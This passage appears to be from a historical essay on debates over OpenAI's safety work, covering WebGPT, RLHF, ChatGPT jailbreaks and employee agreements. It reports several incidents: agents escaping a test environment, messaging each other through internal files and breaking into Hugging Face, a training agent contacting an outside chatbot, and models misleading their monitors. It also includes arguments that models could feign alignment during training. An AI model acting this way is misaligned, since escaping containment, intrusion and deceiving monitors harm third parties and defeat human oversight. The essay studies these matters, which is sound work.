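Hilton also denied that most of OpenAI's alignment staff had left to found Anthropic. Of the seven people on the main alignment team at the time of the split, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. Habryka accepted the numbers but thought they would mislead readers, because many people who had joined OpenAI out of concern for safety worked in other roles, often as engineers. As he understood it, a large group of them had disagreed with the leadership, mostly over safety, and Dario Amodei had taken many of them to Anthropic.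 The commenter Howie Lempel posted a list of senior people who had left, but warned against reading too much into it. The team of seven excluded interpretability researchers, and Hilton wrote that most of OpenAI's interpretability work had stopped after the split. Hilton later added that the figure did not give a complete picture, and in December 2023 he regretted mentioning Anthropic at all.

Adam Scholl said Hilton's post had an effect much like safetywashing, which means presenting work or a company as safer than it is by calling it safety work, though he did not accuse Hilton of intending this. He argued that almost nobody held three of the five "misconceptions," so the post seemed to answer OpenAI's critics while avoiding what they actually said. For example, Hilton showed that OpenAI knew about the danger of a race between AI companies, but critics usually said that OpenAI knew and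 made the race worse anyway.

Another commenter rewrote the post as a defence of the cigarette maker Philip Morris. Hilton replied that such rhetoric was an excellent way to discourage OpenAI employees from ever talking to the alignment community. When a reader objected that this was inappropriate coming from an employee, he said he had meant other employees, and apologised if it had sounded like a threat to leave.

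### Christiano on why OpenAI did not slow down

One reader asked why leaders who believed AI might end life on Earth would keep building it. Paul Christiano gave the most informative answer in the thread, drawing on his time at OpenAI.

Christiano wrote that many people at OpenAI thought better hardware and research elsewhere mostly determined when dangerous AI would arrive. They also cared more about who built it, and how, than about whether it arrived somewhat sooner. Compared with their critics, they thought misalignment was less of a risk and worried more about conflict between countries. Christiano thought the most important difference might be that they expected very little useful alignment research to come from extra time so long before dangerous AI arrived.

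Some early staff had also argued that slowing down would be dangerous because of a "hardware overhang". If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers who stop for six years can restart with eight times as much for the same money. Progress that would have come in stages could then come all at once. Christiano thought this effect was real, and probably mattered more than the direct work safety researchers would have done if AI had moved more slowly five years earlier. But he did not think it justified the acceleration. He told a commenter who asked how these views fitted together that acceleration had done greater harm in other ways, such as by giving the safety community less time to grow.

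Christiano thought OpenAI had meaningfully shortened timelines (the estimated time until AI is powerful enough to be dangerous) without thinking enough about the downsides. He said safety-minded staff had opposed several of the decisions responsible, and that this had contributed to many departures, though not directly to his own. He also thought that a desire to have an impact and enjoy AI's short-term benefits drove much of what the company did, and that a company focused on the long-term future would not deploy improved systems. But he believed people on LessWrong overrated the harm OpenAI had done so far.

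Hilton gave a similar explanation on the EA Forum. He thought OpenAI worried about unknown developers misusing AGI, expected more capable models to help alignment research, and earned revenue for reasons unrelated to existential risk where it saw no conflict with reducing that risk. Christiano thought there was a conflict and that OpenAI had underweighted it.

### WebGPT and the charge of lip service

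The debate over whether safety-minded staff could do harm centred on WebGPT, a model that could search Bing and follow links. OpenAI trained it using people's judgements of its answers. Hilton had worked on WebGPT and regarded it as research into making models truthful.

Habryka called OpenAI's work on giving GPT-3 a web browser roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and thought it was among the most harmful things OpenAI had done. He feared that other developers would copy the approach, as a start-up called Adept already seemed to be doing, though he did not think GPT-3 itself was dangerous with a browser. He expected that training models to win human approval while they take many kinds of action online would make later models more strategic and more deceptive, and that it would make AI more profitable and so attract more investment. Habryka guessed that the average OpenAI researcher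 shortened timelines about ten times as efficiently as one at DeepMind and perhaps a hundred times as efficiently as one at a company like Facebook. He presented these figures as impressions, without a calculation.

Christiano thought that almost all of the acceleration came from training larger models and from products that generated money and hype, and that WebGPT did little of either. He thought the main danger was making models smarter, and that a model smart enough to cause a disaster with internet access could very likely cause one without it. Confining such a model would at best create a "super unstable situation", in which a single leak would be catastrophic. He argued that developers should instead build models that would not attack them if given the chance. Habryka agreed that relying on confinement was a bad plan, but feared that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would do so anyway.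 Another commenter found that Facebook had published work on a language model with search access six months before WebGPT, which makes it hard to hold OpenAI responsible for the whole direction.

Both men's fears look better founded now. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Kelvin Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Models trained to act online had become strategic enough to do real damage, as Habryka had feared, and confinement had failed, as Christiano had warned it might. The incident does not show that WebGPT sped any of this up.

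John Wentworth was harsher under the same post. He wrote that Hilton seemed to confuse "paying lip service" to safe AGI with actually trying to build it, and that the count of 30 alignment researchers was probably too high. Wentworth considered all of OpenAI's work on human feedback to be capabilities research presented as alignment. Christiano replied that plenty of machine learning researchers thought Wentworth's own research was useless, but that they would still be wrong to say Wentworth was not working on alignment.

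Wentworth answered that he used the phrase only for work that did not even attempt to solve the problems that could kill everyone. He said he would be proved wrong if someone on the project had seriously considered whether it would reduce the chance of extinction, and if a negative answer could have stopped the project. Wentworth thought Hilton's account of his own motives failed this test because it addressed neither condition.

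Christiano said he had talked to the WebGPT team early on, when they were wondering whether the risks were significant, and had told them that the case for worrying seemed very weak. He believed the project probably would not have gone ahead if the arguments for harm had been more convincing. Wentworth wrote that this did "indeed falsify my position". He withdrew the charge of lip service and apologised, but still thought RLHF made alignment harder.

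Wentworth was right to apologize given the evidence he had, but that evidence is narrow. He had first stated his test for people who worked on RLHF, and Christiano's testimony was about one related project. Christiano also said he was guessing about what the team would have done if the arguments had been stronger, which was the crucial part of his testimony. He thought the WebGPT decision was unusually responsive to argument, and he feared that in other cases OpenAI was "fairly likely to do risky things" despite good arguments against them. His testimony is therefore much better evidence that the researchers were sincere than that the company had good judgement.

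Habryka also gave some ground when a commenter pointed out that several InstructGPT authors plainly cared about safety, saying he would be more hesitant to infer people's motives. But he did not want to drop the subject, because what OpenAI's staff would do with extremely powerful AI depended on their motives. He still found he could best predict most of them by assuming they wanted to build impressive things, "sometimes with a thin safety veneer on top".

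### The cases for and against taking the job

On the EA Forum, people asked why a movement that feared advanced AI was so friendly to the people building it. In August 2022 one user noted that the usual defence was that less careful companies would build it anyway, but that Meta, one of the companies people named, had just released an unimpressive chatbot. Another user replied that the chatbot was a poor guide to Meta's abilities. Meta had also released a language model the size of GPT-3 that May, though in Meta's own tests it was weaker than GPT-3, which was almost two years older.

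Another thread proposed shunning people who took capabilities jobs, as the poster thought one would shun a lobbyist for nuclear arms makers. The replies made several arguments for working at a leading company:

- Safety-minded employees had set up the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind.
- If they stayed away, companies would hire people who cared less.
- Having fewer companies in the lead would make it easier for them to agree on a delay.
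- Capabilities work was among the best training for alignment research, so someone might do one and then the other.

The poster doubted that most people who planned to switch to safety ever did, and worried that safety research would be useless if it concluded that a system was unsafe and nobody stopped. The poster suggested asking people for specific commitments before giving them the benefit of the doubt. Others thought that shunning would drive people away from alignment. One participant took a middle position, resolving to tell capabilities researchers that their work was very harmful while staying cordial with them.

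The argument about replacement applies to good work as well as harm. If the next applicant would be 90% as productive, taking a capabilities job adds only a tenth of the harm the job does, and taking a safety job likewise adds only a tenth of the good. The argument therefore supports joining a safety team only if such teams struggle to fill posts. There was some evidence that they did, since Hilton expected OpenAI's leaders to enthusiastically welcome any talented researcher who wanted to lead a new alignment effort.

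The poster also summarised a calculation by OpenAI's Richard Ngo that gaining one safety researcher for every five capabilities researchers might be worth it. Hilton's figures give about 3.3 capabilities researchers for each alignment researcher. If Habryka was right that 20 of the 30 alignment researchers should be counted as capabilities researchers, the ratio was 12 to one. Someone who accepted a ratio of five to one would approve of OpenAI by Hilton's count and reject it by Habryka's, so the argument over how to classify InstructGPT had practical consequences for careers. But the ratio is a way of judging the whole company, and an applicant needs to know what one more person would change.

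*Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (Bensinger and Soares, 2022), published on 7 December, made the most systematic case against the company's work. Soares held that every AGI developer should pause capabilities research or, failing that, stop publishing it. He thought the field already had more systems to study than it understood, and mainly lacked progress on problems that researchers had to solve one after another. He also argued that a company didn't have to wait for its rivals, because stopping would give everyone slightly more time even if no other company followed.

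Soares praised OpenAI for its charter, its security, its willingness to argue with critics, and for having had people from effective altruism on its board. He rated it about level with DeepMind, possibly a little behind Anthropic, and well ahead of Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory. Still, he thought OpenAI was harmful overall because its capabilities work outweighed everything else, and he did not want his praise to encourage anyone to join the race. This is an argument against taking capabilities jobs, but it leaves open whether a larger alignment team would make OpenAI safer or more dangerous.

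A commenter on LessWrong challenged even the argument against capabilities jobs. The commenter estimated that if the 20% of capabilities researchers most worried about alignment all quit, AGI would take only 5–10% longer to arrive. That is one or two years if AGI is 20 years away, and three to six months if it is five. The companies would be left with only the less worried researchers. The percentages were guesses, but they show why timelines mattered so much to the choice. If AGI is closer, resignations delay it by less time, and more depends on who is working at the companies when it is built.

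By 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours had moved towards a compromise. According to one commenter, its job board had stopped listing general roles at OpenAI and DeepMind and showed only jobs in alignment, security and abuse prevention. Four years later, a participant who had defended capabilities jobs as training conceded that the poster who wanted to shun people had been much closer to the truth, but added that both of them should first have asked whether capabilities and safety research could be clearly separated.

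### What former employees were free to say

A few people noticed at the time that non-disparagement agreements, contracts not to criticise the company, weakened all this testimony. One commenter on Hilton's post was troubled that former staff had signed them, because the lack of public complaints was then weaker evidence than it seemed. In December another commenter wrote that the agreements prevented people who had left the alignment team from explaining exactly why they left.

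The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in May 2024. As Willison (2024) quoted her, the agreement forbade former employees ever to criticise OpenAI or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, often worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also commented on Hilton's draft, gave up his shares to avoid signing. In a statement reprinted by Fortune (2024), Hilton said he had signed when he left in 2023 "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". Altman confirmed that the clause existed but said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares back. OpenAI then dropped the clause from its standard paperwork and said it would release former staff from it, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual.

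*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and named Christiano as one who might have. If he did, the agreement does not seem to have silenced him, because he openly criticised OpenAI's judgement and motives in his 2022 comments. Hilton wrote his original post before he left, so the agreement did not affect it either, but he was then writing about his employer, whose chief executive had reviewed the text. The agreement does cast doubt on Hilton's first review of his post, from December 2023, which he wrote while bound by the agreement. He later said that the review's tone, at least, did not reflect his views.

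Beth Barnes, a former employee who later led research at the evaluation group METR, thought people were overrating the clause. She had signed, and did not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. In her experience, confidentiality agreements, which covered anything a person had seen inside, did more to suppress criticism of AI companies. So did the companies' informal power to stop collaborating or make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and researchers' wish to look neutral. Hilton agreed that the effect depended on how each person understood the contract, and thought enforcing it would have made OpenAI look extremely bad.

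### Leike's resignation and the 2026 dismissals

Leike, who had written OpenAI's plan, gave the strongest testimony against the company. Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI created his Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The National's *Former OpenAI executive says safety has taken a backseat* (2024) reported that OpenAI then dissolved the team.

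Leike soon joined a competitor, so he was not a disinterested witness. But he had been the best-known optimist about doing alignment research inside OpenAI, and he was describing resources he had tried to get. In *OpenAI: Exodus*, Zvi Mowshowitz listed seven safety researchers who had left OpenAI within six months. Three of them, Leike, Kokotajlo and Ryan Lowe, had given Hilton feedback on his post.

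In May 2024 Hilton still stood by the individual points of fact in his testimony, but he was less sure what OpenAI's leaders had believed or cared about, and thought he might have overstated how good a place it was to work. In March 2026 he added a note to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* saying that many of its claims no longer held and that he no longer shared many of its opinions. He also warned readers that the company and its leadership had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements". He did not withdraw the staffing figures, but the post's assurance that the people in charge would respond to evidence, which was what outsiders had most needed from an insider, proved unreliable.

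Later reorganisations have weakened the case for trying to influence OpenAI from inside. The company disbanded a seven-person team devoted to its mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Calcalist reported that, days after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also disbanded the Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models. People who had joined to build up a safety team could not count on the team lasting. Closing a team does not prove that its work has stopped, however, and OpenAI moved the seven to other teams.

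On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. According to Chan, Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

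OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the company had previously fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks. Even on OpenAI's account, the dispute is about the restraint that Barnes had put first in 2024. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause but kept its confidentiality rules, which safety researchers must still follow if they want to warn anyone outside the company.

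## ChatGPT's release and what users' tests of it showed

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public website. Forum users who had relied on papers, theory and insiders' accounts could now test one of the company's newest models themselves. This model had actually been trained with RLHF, unlike the one in janus's mode-collapse post.

### What OpenAI released and which faults it admitted

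In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT that could hold a conversation. It was based on a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. The RLHF process was nearly the same as InstructGPT's, but the data was different. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these with the InstructGPT data, which it had turned into dialogue. Trainers also ranked alternative replies from their own chats with the model, and OpenAI used the rankings to train reward models and ran several rounds of reinforcement learning.

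OpenAI admitted five kinds of fault:

- ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were false or made no sense.
- A small change in wording could turn "I don't know" into a correct answer.
- It was wordy and repeated stock phrases.
- It usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant, when it should have asked.
- It would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, despite efforts to make it refuse.

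OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's wordiness on its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. This is a mild case of the incentive to look good that John Wentworth had warned about in August.

OpenAI asked users to report bad outputs and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits. It was particularly interested in harm that could occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning when nobody was trying to cause it.

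### Whether the jailbreaks took OpenAI by surprise

Many users tried to get the model to give answers it was trained to refuse. By the end of the first day they had found several kinds of prompts that worked, known as jailbreaks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected examples in a LessWrong post on 2 December. He noted that OpenAI already seemed to be adding safeguards, and a commenter later found that jailbreaks copied word for word from the post no longer worked.

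Mowshowitz's post included an explanation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI had probably believed it was trying hard at precautions, but had nobody on its team who was "really creative about breaking stuff", let alone as creative as the whole internet.

Paul Christiano replied that this showed a poor understanding of what was going on. OpenAI had said in its announcement that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions, and he thought the attacks were easy to find. He believed OpenAI very likely knew about such failures and had reasonably decided to release the model anyway. He argued that the extra harm was small because people could easily find the information with a search engine. He thought OpenAI probably cared most about avoiding bad publicity and not nudging ordinary users in bad directions, and that a safeguard people had to work to get around mostly addressed both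 concerns. He added that a visible failure would give other researchers a reason to try to do better.

Yudkowsky questioned OpenAI's competence, because a team that cannot imagine how its safeguards will fail cannot be trusted with a system whose first failure is fatal. Christiano's account instead raises a question about priorities, namely how bad a known fault must be before the company delays a release. If OpenAI knew the safeguards were weak, hiring better people to attack them would not have changed much. Christiano wrote that the real limit was that OpenAI "doesn't have a working strategy".

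The announcement supports Christiano's point that OpenAI knew jailbreaks were possible, but it doesn't show that OpenAI expected so many so soon. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone at OpenAI had written down a prediction specific enough to be wrong, and suggested a way to settle such disputes in future. Before a launch, a company could publish hashes of the worst attacks it knew about. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. If users then found only those attacks, the company could prove it had known about them.

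Yudkowsky based his impression partly on ChatGPT's habit of denying abilities it had. He assumed that OpenAI had trained it to make those denials and believed they were true. Christiano thought there was almost no chance of that. He guessed that trainers had written a few true statements about the model's limits, and that the model had generalised from them to false ones. One commenter found that ChatGPT denied being able to generate random numbers about 80% of the time, an answer OpenAI had no obvious reason to teach it. Yudkowsky accepted that OpenAI had not trained the replies individually. Elsewhere on the forums, a writer who had used Yudkowsky's remark against OpenAI agreed, when challenged, that the jailbreaks were only weak evidence, because they had done no known damage and might have been part of the plan.

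When OpenAI staff later described what they had expected of ChatGPT, they mostly discussed how popular it would be. Willison (2025) reprinted Sam Altman's launch-day posts, in which he called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release", and a remark that Greg Brockman, another of the company's leaders, made to Forbes: "None of us were that enamored by it." According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), about 10% of the early testers used the model every day, and two of them talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took this as a sign that people would keep using it. John Schulman made the final decision to launch with two weeks of November left. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Jan Leike said the team had been surprised and was still trying to catch up. OpenAI misjudged the demand, whatever it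 knew about the jailbreaks.

### Why confident falsehoods were the harder fault

Christiano thought the model's confident false statements were a much bigger problem than the jailbreaks, and that there was a plausible case for delaying the release until OpenAI had some fix. Unlike a jailbreak, which requires a user who wants the forbidden answer, a false answer can mislead someone who asked an honest question.

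Wei Dai asked why language models' tendency to make things up, an embarrassing fault, was taking years to fix. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on ChatGPT, answered that models learn to make things up when they are trained to predict text, because that training doesn't reward them for admitting ignorance. Imitating human demonstrations can make this worse, since a trainer may include facts the model hasn't learned, which teaches it to state things whether or not it has learned them.

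Reinforcement learning could in principle correct the habit by penalising false answers more than admissions of ignorance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a false answer costs $c$. A model that has probability $p$ of being right does better by answering only if

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c=1$ the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and with $c=19$ only when it is more than 95% sure. Christiano pointed out that the original form of RLHF could not teach this difference, because it learned only which of two answers people preferred, not by how much. Whether $c$ was 1 or 19, raters would prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a false answer.

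Hilton added that even a model that answered only when it was 95% sure would sometimes be wrong. He worried most about raters' own factual mistakes, because more training does not fix them and they directly reward deception. He guessed that these mistakes caused only a minority of the false answers. He speculated that about 100 times as much human feedback, with carefully designed rewards, would be plenty to get models to express their uncertainty well, and he expected that making them resist jailbreaks in practice would be even easier. But he did not want anyone to conclude from such a success that aligning much smarter models would be as easy.

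More generally, Wei Dai argued that safety would tend to lag behind capability because developers have far less data for safety. By Hilton's figures, GPT-3 had learned from about 300 billion fragments of text, while WebGPT had used about 20,000 human comparisons. Hilton agreed that this was a problem at the time, but thought larger models might need less feedback. In the long run, he cared more about the quality of the feedback than the amount.

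### Scott Alexander's argument that companies do not control their AI

Later in December the blogger Scott Alexander, whom many people on the forums read, used the jailbreaks to make a broader argument. He wrote that OpenAI badly wanted a chatbot that journalists could not trick into saying something racist, and that its very able staff had worked hard on this with the best technique they knew. Users still got the forbidden answers, and the model sometimes failed in ways no human would. Alexander concluded that the world's leading AI companies could not control their AIs. He said people in the field freely admitted that they had no better technique ready for more powerful systems.

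Alexander expected more training to make failures rarer but not eliminate them. Redwood Research had tried to train a story-writing model never to write violent scenes, and had needed 6,000 examples of failure to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 examples halved it again, 60,000 would cut it to about a thousandth of its original level. A model that started out failing once in 100 answers would then still fail about 1,000 times in 100 million. Alexander also thought that fixing one fault could cause another. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, so punishing unhelpful answers can encourage false ones, and punishing false answers can encourage offensive ones.

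Finally, Alexander argued that an AI smarter than ChatGPT could work out that it was in training, behave well until training ended, and then do as it liked. He predicted that OpenAI would probably solve its immediate publicity problem, perhaps reaching the usual standard of computer security, where only a few determined experts can break in. He thought this approach would stop working once a single failure could be disastrous, or once an AI had reason to hide its failures.

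The usual objection is that a chatbot's failure to refuse reveals little about a more powerful system's goals. One forum commenter wrote, "ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself." The user supplies the harmful aim and the model complies, which is misuse and needs different remedies from a model with harmful aims of its own. Some people counted jailbreaks as evidence of human control, since they show a person getting a model to do what that person wants. Another commenter replied that an AI agent pursuing a long-term goal would have its own reasons to get around its restrictions. If developers corrected the agents they caught, they would favour agents that got around restrictions unnoticed.

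The objection is right about part of Alexander's case. The jailbreaks showed a failure of control, because OpenAI could not rule out a kind of output it had tried hard to prevent. But they were not evidence that a model would feign good behaviour. Alexander supported that claim with the same theoretical argument that critics of OpenAI's August plan had used.

Better evidence came from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart left messages for one another in files on an internal software service and reached the internet through the same service. The agents were taking OpenAI's own cybersecurity test, so this was not customer misuse, and OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible. The incident does not show that the agents had long-term goals, but it is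 a counterexample to the objection that restrictions fail only when a user attacks them.

### Hype, competition and public alarm

Christiano thought that if releasing ChatGPT was a mistake, it was mostly because it would generate hype, draw more companies into the field and speed up progress towards disaster. By March 2023 MIT Technology Review was describing a new gold rush around language models, joined by companies and investors worldwide. OpenAI's staff are unlikely to have given this risk much weight, since they had not expected the launch to be so successful.

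Others had worried about competition before the gold rush was visible. Nate Soares called for a pause on 7 December, a week after the launch. Four days later, Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, the company behind the mode-collapse post, debated Christiano in a written conversation that later appeared on the EA Forum. Alfour was pessimistic because he saw a race to the bottom between companies, thought alignment was hard in ways people are bad at dealing with, and saw little time to get better at it.

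One commenter on Mowshowitz's post took some comfort from the release because journalists were looking for harms, the public was trying to break the model, and the worst harm so far was very small. The commenter argued that if companies promptly released each slightly stronger model, the first serious accident would frighten people without ruining civilisation, and governments would then regulate AI or spend more on safety. The commenter therefore thought it was a mistake to shame researchers out of publishing flawed models, as critics had done with Meta's science model Galactica that November.

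Christiano doubted that the warnings would be clear enough. He expected some safety methods to fail only once AI was powerful enough to make the failure irreversible, because a deceptive system has most to gain from acting when it can win. He thought there would be "at least some kind of warning shot" but perhaps no giant one. He also expected that when AI was used for hacking, people would call it misuse and tell companies to monitor their customers. The commenter agreed with much of this and narrowed the claim to say only that the world was now less likely to fail because it hadn't seriously tried. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" in August 2026, according to 日本時事新聞.

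### Learning from release, then and now

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a step in "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing gradually stronger systems and applying the lessons of each to the next. It said that earlier releases, including GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, had informed ChatGPT's safeguards, and it hoped users would reveal problems it did not know about.

The best evidence for this in the December threads came from Anthropic, which had paid 324 people to attack a similar model of its own. One commenter compared their attempts with what the public did to ChatGPT and found that they had got much less out of Anthropic's best model. This is partly a matter of numbers. If one person in 1,000 would think of a particular attack, the chance that at least one of 324 testers finds it is

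$$1-0.999^{324}\approx 28\%$$

Among a million users, about 1,000 would think of it.

Christiano read the same study differently. Anthropic's own staff had informally found a type of attack missing from the paid testers' data, so he thought a company could discover its safeguards' failures without releasing anything. He agreed that release was a cheap way to find more attacks and learn how bad the worst ones were. But he thought OpenAI already understood these failures internally, so he suspected that it overstated the value of learning from users to justify releasing products faster.

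OpenAI learned something from ChatGPT's users, since it apparently blocked specific jailbreaks within days. This worked because the failures were visible and did little harm, and because OpenAI could change the model afterwards. Learning from users in this way doesn't help when a model does damage before anyone outside the company can use it, as happened in July 2026.

OpenAI now does much more of its checking before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and use by the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company must review both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models used by staff can access the internet, internal messages and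 the company's source code, so OpenAI tests their alignment before staff use them, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. It also sends its most capable models to outside testers before public release.

OpenAI has already learned lessons at the research stage. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then built a central control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published that same month, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also still learns from release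 by investigating users and model behaviour after launch.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Mills does not name the sources, so outsiders cannot tell how widespread the view is. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

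One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use, though Anthropic's spokesperson said that doing so "doesn't make it safe." It would prevent public misuse, but it would also give up the outside testing that exposed ChatGPT's weaknesses in a day. The companies' own tests would then matter more, and Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors.
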